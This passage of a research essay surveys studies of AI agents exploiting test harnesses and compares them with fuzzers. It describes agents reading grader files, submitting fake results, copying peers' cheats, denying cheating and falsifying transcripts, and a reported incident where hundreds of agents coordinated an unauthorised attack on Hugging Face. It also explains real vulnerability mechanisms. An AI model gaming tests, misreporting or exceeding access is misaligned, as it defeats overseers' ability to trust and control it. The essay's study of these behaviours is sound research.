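The annotators also recorded the condition that made each exploit possible. In 43% of cases, none of their categories fitted. About half of their notes on these cases describe attempts that relied on something the scorer didn't use, like the edit to the Lean cache. It is impossible to tell from the failed edit alone whether the agent acted out of habit or followed a plan based on a wrong guess about the harness.

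### First and repeated exploits across a sequence of games

An agent that keeps its memory between tasks can carry a discovery from one to the next. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) studied this by planting flaws in text-based games and automatically detecting when an agent used them. The agent plays by issuing commands and can also browse simulated folders. In the paper's version of the word-guessing game Wordle, a file in one of these folders contains the secret word, and opening that file counts as a hack.

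GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 sequences of ten games, with full memory of the earlier games in the sequence. They often played several games before their first hack. Once a model hacked, it almost always hacked again, at a rate well above its overall average. Two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never hacked in this set-up.

The hacking rate can be higher after the first hack even if the agent learned nothing. Suppose half of the sequences come from an agent that hacks in 90% of games and the other half from one that never hacks. The overall rate is 45% and the rate after a first hack is 90%, yet neither agent has changed. However, the first agent would nearly always hack in its first game. An agent with a constant 20% chance per game might well first hack late in a sequence, but it would then hack in only 20% of the later games. If an agent first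 hacks late and then hacks in almost every later game, that suggests something changed during the sequence.

The agent's behavior probably changed because it found the file and remembered it. In one trace, Gemini noted that a decrypted file had helped in the previous game and investigated whether the same approach would work again. The results therefore seem to show both exploration, which leads to the first hack, and learning from feedback, which leads the agent to repeat it. The agent's memory serves the same function as a fuzzer's queue. It is less clear what happened before the first hack. The agent may have searched the folders and missed the file, or it may not have searched until it had lost a few games.

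Roth and colleagues also varied how well they hid the file. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt told the agent where the file was. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and buried among many others, with the key in a separate folder. Hacking became less common as the file became harder to find. Qwen and Kimi always opened the file when the prompt gave its location, but never at the other five levels. Both models were evidently willing to use the answer, but at those levels they either did not look for the file or did not find it. However, an agent may take a prompt that gives a file's location as permission to open it.

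Making the games harder led most models to hack more. The researchers made Wordle harder, for example, by cutting the number of guesses from six to two. One model with two guesses read the game's source code, noticed that the game fills out a short guess with letters from the secret word, and planned to submit a single letter. In another trace, Gemini rejected the same trick because it broke the rules, but still looked for where the game stored the word. Rejecting the trick suggests that Gemini does not automatically use every flaw it finds.

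Roth and colleagues regard repetition as a sign that the hacks are deliberate. Repetition makes an accident unlikely, but an agent could repeat an earlier action from memory without reconsidering it. The researchers acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and their detector counts the opening whether or not the agent uses the answer.

### When honest work becomes harder

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured how often 13 models take shortcuts on tasks that also have an honest solution. The tasks include cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. The harness calculates the correct answers outside the agent's environment. A separate set of rules identifies exploits from the log, so a run with a correct answer can still count as an exploit.

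In one task, the agent has to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done as intended. OpenAI's o3 used two calls: it listed the task folder, found a file of precomputed identifiers meant for the grader, and copied them. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the script that checks submissions, worked out that the script never loads the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented results.

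Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 (0.6%), which share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero). This fits the evidence that models discover and retain exploits during reinforcement learning, but all of the later training differed between the two models, so the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

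The benchmark also has harder variants of its tasks, with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks. All 13 models exploited these variants more often than the originals. The rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. Chance could explain the increase for a model that started at zero, but it is unlikely to explain an increase in all 13.

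*Reward Hacking Benchmark* attributes the increase to the difference in effort between solving a task honestly and exploiting a flaw. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, while the exploits were supposed to stay equally easy. An agent that compares the two options would choose the exploit more often as honest work gets longer. The increase could also occur because a longer run gives an agent more chances to stumble on a flaw, or because more failures trigger a habit of exploiting flaws. The exploits may also have become easier to find, since the hard variants contain more decoy files, which the benchmark's access policy groups with cached answers.

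Exploits also became more common when the agent had to complete several tasks in a row, with a sharp rise when the sequence reached five tasks. The fifth task in each series is the first whose result the agent can't check, because the grader uses hidden data. An agent may be more tempted to take a shortcut when it can't tell whether its honest work is good enough. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the agent's ability to check its work separately from sequence length.

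Among models that reveal their reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale. One agent considered changing the number of iterations in a speed test and judged this "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". A goal-directed strategy would produce this kind of comparison, if the stated reasoning reflects how the model chose. The other 28% of episodes gave no rationale, so their cause is unclear.

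Combined changes to the harness reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The most effective change on its own was to move the grader out of the agent's reach and make it reject malformed results, which lowered the rate to 3.8%. Individually, restricting file access lowered it to 4.1%, checking each step to 4.4%, and randomising intermediate results to 5.2%. Task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8% after the combined changes, so the agents could evidently do most of the work without the shortcuts.

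The fall in exploits does not show what caused them. Once the benchmark no longer included the folder with the precomputed identifiers, o3 solved the log task honestly, but an agent acting from habit could not have copied a missing file either. *BenchShield* estimates that a separate scoring environment would close most routes that depend on hidden files or on control over the scorer. However, it would not have stopped the Lean exploit, which reached the scorer through the patch the agent was supposed to submit.

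### How often current models exploit their tests

The models in that benchmark are now at least a year old. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from the same period exploited bugs in its scoring code, even though they disavowed cheating when asked about it. Roth and colleagues cite METR's finding that o3 did so in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

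News reports in December 2026 suggested a large improvement in the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the reward-hacking test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives these rates:

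| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Besides harness exploits, Gray Swan's rates count cases where an agent crosses a boundary or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In one example from Faisal, an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. The small differences at the top mean little. If each scenario had only one variant, the test would have 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single run.

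A model might also score well because it recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested this on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they suggest that a low rate in an obvious test may not carry over to ordinary use.

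A model's exploit rate also depends on the choice of tasks, so no single rate applies to every harness. On a wider set of tests that peralice helped to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two have the same rate in Gray Swan's test. Roth and colleagues found similar variation among 12 models. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the hidden solution files but exploited planted bugs in 28% of game sequences.

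### Reading a trace for its cause

A run with few, well-aimed probes counts against blind search. Suppose that an agent could make 50 plausible edits in a folder and that only one raises the score. If it tries them in random order without repeats, its chance of finding the right one within two tries is 2/50, or 4%. If an agent that has understood the scorer succeeds within two tries 80% of the time, a quick success is 20 times as likely under strategy as under blind search:

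$$\frac{0.80}{0.04} = 20.$$

This ratio applies only if the reader did not choose the run because it succeeded quickly, since about 40 of every 1,000 blind searches would succeed that quickly by luck. A learned habit can produce the right edit on the first try, so we cannot tell habit from strategy by counting probes. A run with many varied failures, in which the agent keeps whatever improves the result, looks like search, although a strategist with poor information may also fail often. The strategist's failures should become more specific as it learns about the harness.

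Reading the scorer before acting is some evidence of strategy, but training can reinforce the reading along with the edit. Stronger evidence is an exploit that depends on what the agent has just read. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read a script that never loaded the model file, then left that file empty. A memorised edit would fit the details of an unfamiliar script only by luck. The Lean exploit is harder to judge because the debugging option is part of Lean, so the agent could have learned about it in training.

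A reader of an agent's log can also misjudge whether an exploit took place. *BenchShield* gave a language model the task, the agent's log and the final result of 40 runs and asked whether each run contained reward hacking. The model was right only 36% of the time, missing most of the exploits and accusing most of the honest runs. The paper's own system, which also uses records from the harness, was right 96% of the time on the runs where it gave a verdict. Conclusions drawn from a log about why an agent cheated need even more care.

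The three main studies recorded different parts of the process.

| Quantity | *BenchShield* | Roth and colleagues | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the first exploit | Position within the run | Game within the sequence | Not reported |
| Failed probes before the exploit | Not counted separately | Not reported | Not reported |
| Inspection before the exploit | Position within the run | Selected traces | Logged, but used only to classify exploits |
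| Frequency of exploits | Not measurable, because of the selection | Measured | Measured |
| Stated reasons | Not inferred | Selected traces | Share of episodes with a rationale |

All three lack the number of failed probes, which would be the most useful evidence for distinguishing search from the other explanations. The annotators of the 456 runs counted repeated attempts through the same channel as one episode, so the totals can be the same for an agent that succeeded at once and one that failed 30 times first. The logs behind *Reward Hacking Benchmark* contain every command and file access, so a researcher could count the failures from them.

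## How finds spread when many agents run in parallel

When several agents run at once and can read each other's work, the search that led to an exploit may be recorded in another agent's log. If an agent reads another agent's solution and then rewrites `test.py` on its first try, its own log will show no failed probes, and someone who reads only that log could mistake copying for insight. Fuzzers also build on each other's finds, because their developers designed them to.

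### How parallel fuzzers share a corpus

A developer with eight processor cores can run eight copies of AFL++ on the same program. If the copies work separately and one gets past a difficult check, the other seven still have to do so themselves. *Parallel Fuzzing*, in AFL++'s documentation, describes how each copy can keep its queue in a shared directory and periodically look through the inputs that others have found. To save time, one main copy reads from all the others, and they read only from the main copy. An input found by any copy can then become a starting point for all of them. Fuzzing researchers call such a collection of inputs a corpus.

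*Facilitating Parallel Fuzzing with mutually-exclusive Task Distribution* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which each copy of a fuzzer borrows only the seeds that bring new coverage. In *UltraFuzz* (2020), a system for fuzzing on many machines, each copy runs new seeds itself to update its own coverage record. Different kinds of fuzzers can also exchange seeds, as in *EnFuzz* (2018). The vulnerability-finding system *ATLANTIS* (2025) adds inputs written by language models to the shared corpus.

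Sharing makes the copies' collections fairly homogeneous over time, according to AFL++'s documentation. Copies with similar collections tend to explore the same code. *DynamiQ* (Yan, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reduces this duplication by dividing the program among the fuzzers. At intervals, a monitor scores each function by how much of its code remains uncovered, how much progress the fuzzers have made there recently and how central it is to the program. It then assigns each fuzzer a group of functions. In tests on 18 programs, DynamiQ had the highest average coverage on 14. It found eight distinct bugs in 24 hours, while five rival systems each found three to five.

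Copying a find can also produce many more events than discoveries. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery*, duplicated a fuzzer's whole queue whenever it triggered a bug and continued from that point in several branches. With the same processor time, the branches triggered bugs at 1.4 to 2.8 times the rate of eight AFL++ copies sharing a corpus, but they found more distinct bugs on only five of eight programs. Branches that start from the same find probably often trigger the same bugs again.

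### A cheat in a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether exploits spread between agents in a similar way. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and fixed the design, sample size and main analysis of each experiment in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. Of these, 16,129 used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

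Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct function would fail it. For example, `test_cases.json` might list 3 as the expected output for [1, 2, 3, 4] when the correct output is different. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

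When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 or 16 agents with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code that passed the tests "accepted" and all other code "rejected". In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. The increase seems to have come from a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, rather than from being in a team. In a follow-up, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone with this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they worked in teams without it and with an empty record.

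In later rounds, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because cheats appear in the record more often on problems where the model cheats readily anyway. Other experiments avoided this bias by planting accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
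|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these runs, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed that a cheat had been accepted. The same model cheated in about 30% of runs in peralice's tests, so whether it cheats may depend on the task.

Some agents copied other agents' cheats even after those cheats had been rejected. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

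Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, or may show agents how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Both seem to contribute. Permission alone cannot explain why agents copied rejected cheats. The effect of a "rejected" label is harder to interpret, because the label normally meant that the code had failed the tests. Agents might have avoided copying a rejected cheat because they thought it didn't work. The audit line is clearer, because agents could infer from it that the cheat had passed and brought a penalty. A fuzzer runs the seed it receives and measures the coverage, so another fuzzer's approval would make no difference.

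Even honest work in the record could encourage cheating. When the record showed that six teammates' honest code had failed, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Agents can learn from teammates' failures that honest work will not pass.

The effect also carried over to a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The models' weights never changed, so the earlier cheat influenced agents only through the text in their context, and the notes passed on little of that influence.

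To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Three rounds after the first exposure, the share of cheaters reached 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether a cheat spreads depends heavily on the task.

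Exploits can spread between different models too. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* reports that agents based on small models with public weights induced reward hacking in stronger commercial ones. Reward hacking could also bias task assignment towards the agents that hacked, much as a fuzzer gives more energy to inputs that have done well.

### Counting discoveries after sharing

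Suppose that each agent in a team of 16 has a 7% chance of finding an exploit without help. The chance that at least one finds it in the first round is

$$1 - 0.93^{16} \approx 69\%.$$

If 94% of agents cheat once the record contains an accepted cheat, and 7% cheat otherwise, the expected share of cheaters in the second round is

$$0.69 \times 0.94 + 0.31 \times 0.07 \approx 67\%.$$

When 15 agents on a team use an exploit, only one of them may have discovered it. A developer who treated the agents as independent would conclude that the model finds the exploit in 67% of runs, almost ten times the true rate.

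Comparing the agents' code would not reliably expose the copying. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, including those that had seen a working cheat.

Some of the agents that cheated later would have found the exploit on their own. In the planted-cheat experiments, 44% of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated without an example and 96% cheated with one, so nearly half of those that cheated after seeing an example would probably have cheated anyway. For GPT-4.1, the share is about one in ten. These averages can't be used to tell which agents copied.

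The discovery formulas assume independent attempts, so a developer should count each group of connected agents as one attempt. Vaid's 12 networks contain 3,072 agents but provide only 12 independent samples. An agent's exploit can count separately if the log shows that the agent had not yet seen another agent's work.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI shared finds on a large scale without permission. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed the events for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. To pass a task, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a target program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. For an estimated 30% to 40% of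 the targets, an agent cannot get the flag by exploiting the specified weakness, so an honest agent cannot pass.

OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some found they could leave messages for each other on a service they all used. Many of these agents had impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to get a passing score without solving the task. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked.

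The attack grew much as a find spreads through a shared corpus. After one agent made an initial breakthrough, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of agents left other work to build on it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," which resembles both of Vaid's explanations.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. To read them, they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These AI readers made mistakes, such as inventing differences between two datasets, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators warn that the resulting anecdotes may exaggerate how coordinated the agents were, which weakens any argument from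 those anecdotes that the agents acted strategically.

The transcripts had gaps, and agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 of them. The investigation also covered a limited period, and its agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, so it can't rule out learned habits.

### Parallel search

Some agents duplicated each other's work, much as fuzzers can keep exploring the same code. Agents with impossible tasks tried many routes at once, and one coordinating agent noted "too many duplicate efforts". Two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. No agent used the first mailbox, but the second agent's idea spread after others saw it.

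At least three agents also seem to have solved a technical problem before the agent whose solution became popular. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the earlier solutions did not spread because the agents that found them had not posted easy-to-use versions, although errors in the reconstructed times could also explain the order. Similarly, other copies of a fuzzer cannot use a find until it reaches the shared directory.

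The agents often joined the attack on Hugging Face without a clear idea of how it would help them. An AI reader classified the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found opportunistic exploration in 44 and an interest in the scorer in 97. The investigators did not check these classifications closely.

Other experiments had no immediate use beyond providing information. The agents' environments sometimes restarted for no apparent reason. Some agents first blamed a lack of memory, then dropped that explanation when others reported counterexamples. Later, an agent set up automatic logging to distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. Like AFL, the agents were searching, but they also tested explanations, which AFL never does.

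### Division of labour and sacrifice

One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it.

Division of labour by itself is weak evidence of strategy, because DynamiQ's monitor also assigns work, using a formula its developers wrote. These agents, however, worked out their own assignments as the situation changed. Some of this may have been habit. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

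Agents also risked their own scores to help others. Coordinators asked agents that were low on budget to run experiments that could make their own tasks impossible to complete, or to submit early so that the group could learn about the scorer. An agent concerned only with its own score would have little reason to agree. Those that agreed may have been pursuing the group's success or simply complying with a request; one reasoned, "We should obey collective."

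The better evidence for strategy comes from agents whose decisions, if their stated reasoning is accurate, depended on predicted outcomes. One prepared an experiment on the scorer but cancelled it minutes before submitting because it judged the benefit too small to justify the risk to its own task. Another had a large budget left but agreed to end its run early, reasoning that it was probably already disqualified and had little to lose.

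### Working around a check that did not exist

Within four hours, the agents had a general way to obtain correct flags without solving their tasks, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full investigation. Submitting such a flag would have been enough to pass, but agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not implemented this check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around it.

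Feedback-driven search does not easily explain this effort, because the check never failed anyone, so no result could have taught the agents to work around it. Their false belief about the check came from a document, and it survived because they could not easily test it: submitting normally ended the run. "Belief" here means only that the agents reasoned and acted as if the check were real.

The agents also inferred from this belief that the check would disqualify any agent that had seen its flag too early, so they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs. Random variation would be very unlikely to produce a precaution that fits an imaginary rule so closely.

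Feedback did guide many of the smaller steps. Agents tested their tools, saw some fail and improved them. They were searching for ways to carry out a plan whose purpose depended on what they had read.

Habit is harder to rule out. Training may have rewarded models for making exploits look legitimate when a grader might inspect their work, and the paper may have triggered the same response. The task instructions could also have triggered it, since they warned that an agent would fail if it used anything other than the specified weakness. That warning also made the agents' belief more reasonable.

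Hundreds of agents may have acted on only a few independent readings of the paper, so their number adds less to the argument than it seems to. The agent that started the message board told its successor that the scorer would enforce the check, and others could learn this from the board without reading the paper. There was also no comparison group that had read a version of the paper without the check. To measure how much agents' choices depend on such a belief, researchers would have to plant false information in some runs and leave it out of others.

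## Fuzzers and LLM agents looking for the same flaws

When an agent exploits a test harness without being asked, we have to explain both how it found the flaw and why it used it. If someone told the agent to look for flaws, we already know why, and we can compare its method directly with a fuzzer's. The best evidence for this comparison comes from ordinary software, where agents have found bugs in programs that fuzzers had tested for years.

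### Bugs that coverage does not reveal

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its researchers Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described using the model to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, bugs that an attacker could use. They gave it the source code and ordinary tools, including fuzzers and debuggers, but no instructions for using them. They report finding and validating more than 500 serious vulnerabilities this way.

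One flaw was in CGIF, a library for GIF images. GIF files use a compression method called LZW, which builds a table of sequences that have already appeared and replaces each repeat with a short code. The table has a fixed size, and when it is full, LZW inserts an extra code to clear it. An image that fills the table can therefore grow during compression. CGIF assumes that compressed data will be smaller than the original, so when the data grows, it writes past the end of its memory buffer.

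Carlini and colleagues point out that tests could execute every line and every branch of CGIF and still miss this bug, because triggering it takes a very specific sequence of operations. They base this on how the bug works and do not report running a fuzzer on CGIF for comparison.

A 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, shows the gap in coverage more precisely. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, found the bug. Anthropic states that automated testing tools had hit the faulty line five million times without catching it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain the mechanism in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*.

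FFmpeg's decoder divides a video frame into slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. It sometimes has to check whether two neighbouring blocks belong to the same slice, so it keeps a table of every block's slice number. Each entry has 16 bits and can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535 to mark every block as not yet assigned to a slice. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits, and FFmpeg sets no upper limit on it.

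Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, so the counter stays far below the marker. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one gets the number

$$2^{16} - 1 = 65{,}535.$$

When the decoder checks the neighbour of a block in that slice, it may compare 65,535 with an entry that still holds the marker. The two match, so the decoder treats a nonexistent block as a real neighbour, writes outside its memory and crashes.

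The same line of code runs this comparison for slice 3 and slice 65,535, so coverage does not distinguish them. AFL also counts repeated jumps, but too coarsely to lead it from a few slices to 65,536. An IJON-style hint that rewards a higher slice number might guide a fuzzer there, but someone would first have to suspect that the slice counter mattered. An agent can work that out from the source code.

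Opus 4.6 also ran a fuzzer on GhostScript, which processes PDF files, and then analysed the code by hand, but neither method found anything significant. The model then read the project's change history and found a change that had fixed a security problem. It looked for other calls to the same function, found one without the fix, and wrote a file that crashed the program. In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, it again failed with a fuzzer and manual analysis, then searched for function calls that often cause overflows. One of these calls was in a line that existing fuzzers rarely reached, because an input has to meet many conditions first.

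A mutation-based fuzzer can't change its method after a failure. The agent did, which fits a goal-directed strategy. But checking old fixes for similar mistakes is a standard technique among security researchers, and the model may have learned it as a routine. Anthropic also chose these cases to illustrate its model's advantages, so they may not be typical of the 500.

### How much of the success comes from breadth

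For each project, Carlini and colleagues first had a model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. They then started many agents, each on a different file, beginning with the highest-rated files. This way of assigning files serves much the same purpose as a fuzzer's schedule. Each agent received a prompt that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program". It then read the code, identified a possible vulnerability and ran the program to check whether it was real.

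The most critical bug they found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old. It concerns TCP, a protocol that numbers the bytes sent over a connection so that the receiver can acknowledge which ones have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps between the acknowledged bytes. One acknowledgement should never be able to both delete the only gap and add a new one, because its starting number would have to be both before the gap and after the highest byte acknowledged so far.

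However, the numbers return to 0 after reaching their maximum, and OpenBSD decides which of two comes first by the sign of their difference. Suppose they had 8 bits instead of 32. They would run from 0 to 255, and a difference of 128 or more would count as negative. If the gap starts at 10 and the highest acknowledged byte is 20, an acknowledgement starting at 140 gives

$$140 - 10 = 130 \;\rightarrow\; 130 - 256 = -126 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 140 - 20 = 120.$$

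The first result is negative, so 140 seems to come before 10. The second is positive, so 140 also seems to come after 20. OpenBSD then deletes the only gap, tries to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crashes. The attacker can send such a distant number because the code never checks the start of the range. In this example, 10 of the 256 possible starting numbers work. With 32-bit numbers and the same distance between the two positions, only 10 in 4.3 billion would work, so a random guess would almost never succeed.

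The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. It was one of about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The log of that run alone would not show how wide the search was.

Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which sells a competing system, used small, cheap models to test how much reasoning each run needs. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he isolated the functions behind two of the bugs that Anthropic had publicised and asked eight models to assess them. All eight recognised a 17-year-old overflow in FreeBSD, another operating system, but only one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, reconstructed the full OpenBSD bug.

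*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models received very detailed context, including which part of the code to examine. Some also seem to have been inclined to report a bug whatever code they saw. When Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function, three reported a vulnerability in all three attempts, and only GPT-OSS-120b never did. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a small model could find such a bug by itself.

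In a follow-up, *System Over Model*, Fort removed the hint about location. A simple program passed about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, one at a time, to GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest model. After automatic filtering, hundreds of candidates remained. Fort reviewed the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants and found several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. A weak model can therefore help find new bugs if it examines all the code and something more reliable checks what it flags.

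One such model, tested in *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), ranked a vulnerable function above a harmless one 73% of the time, but above the repaired version of the same function only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Fixed rules selected the candidates, the model only decided which to examine first, and stronger agents and people verified them. The search covered more than 4,000 projects and confirmed 187 memory errors.

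Finding bugs depends on where a system looks and how well it reasons about the code there. More runs can make up for poor choices of where to look, and a good schedule reduces the number of runs needed. An agent can follow a plan within its own file while the project as a whole resembles a broad search.

A reliable oracle makes it practical to search this broadly. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because AddressSanitizer can distinguish real ones from false ones. Similarly, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) credits tools that let the agent check its own work with helping Opus 4.6 find 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. The agents scanned nearly 6,000 files.

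### Systems that combine fuzzing and reasoning

Fuzzers keep an advantage on some software. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) compared tests written by a language model with OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, for three hours per library. The model's tests covered more code in most libraries, especially those that need well-formed input. OSS-Fuzz covered more code in the database sqlite3 and the image library libpng, which have many branches for handling malformed data. Fuzzers easily produce such data by mutating inputs, but the extra coverage rarely revealed functional bugs.

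*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen et al., 2026) combines the two methods. Language models read the code and describe "suspicious points", places where a memory error looks possible. For each point that passes a review, an agent writes a program that generates inputs meant to trigger the error. When an input fails, a fuzzer mutates it while the model prepares its next attempt. A second fuzzer explores the software in the background, starting from seeds that a model wrote.

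FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of 40 vulnerabilities from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US research agency DARPA. The winning team had found 29. The comparison favours FuzzingBrain V2, because the researchers told it which fuzz driver and sanitizer could expose each bug, while the teams had to try all the combinations. Claude Code, a general coding agent, found 26 with the same information and up to two hours of human guidance per task.

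Sheng and colleagues then removed one part at a time. They classified 12 of the 40 vulnerabilities as hard, for example because the faulty code lay at the end of a long chain of function calls.

| Configuration | Found, of 40 | Hard ones found, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36 | 9 |
| Without the background fuzzer | 35 | 8 |
| Without tools that show which code ran | 28 | 1 |
| Without the model-guided fuzzer | 19 | 0 |

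The background fuzzer was the first to find 21 of the 36 vulnerabilities, and the model-guided fuzzer was the first to find the other 15. Without the background fuzzer, the system found only one fewer vulnerability but took about twice as long per find. Which fuzzer finds a bug first is therefore a poor measure of how much each contributes. The third row is relevant to the comparison with fuzzing because it suggests that reasoning about the code was seldom enough for the hard cases, and that the agents also needed feedback from running it.

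One hard case required both reasoning and trial and error. A function used the seconds of a timestamp to look up an entry in a list of 60, numbered 0 to 59. A leap second, the extra second that timekeepers occasionally add to a minute, is numbered 60, so looking it up reads past the end of the list. Most timestamps with a leap second failed an earlier check on the date. After learning that its inputs were not reaching the function, the agent used reasoning to choose a short list of historical leap seconds, then tried them until one passed the check.

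*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) keeps the structure of a fuzzer but replaces mutation with reasoning. Its system, AFuzz, uses reports of old bugs as seeds. An agent works out what caused a bug, looks for other places where the same mistake could occur, and writes code to test each suspicion. AFuzz records "scenario coverage" instead of code coverage, tracking the combinations of location and hypothesis it has already investigated to avoid repeating them. It also schedules the seeds so that reports with different causes come first.

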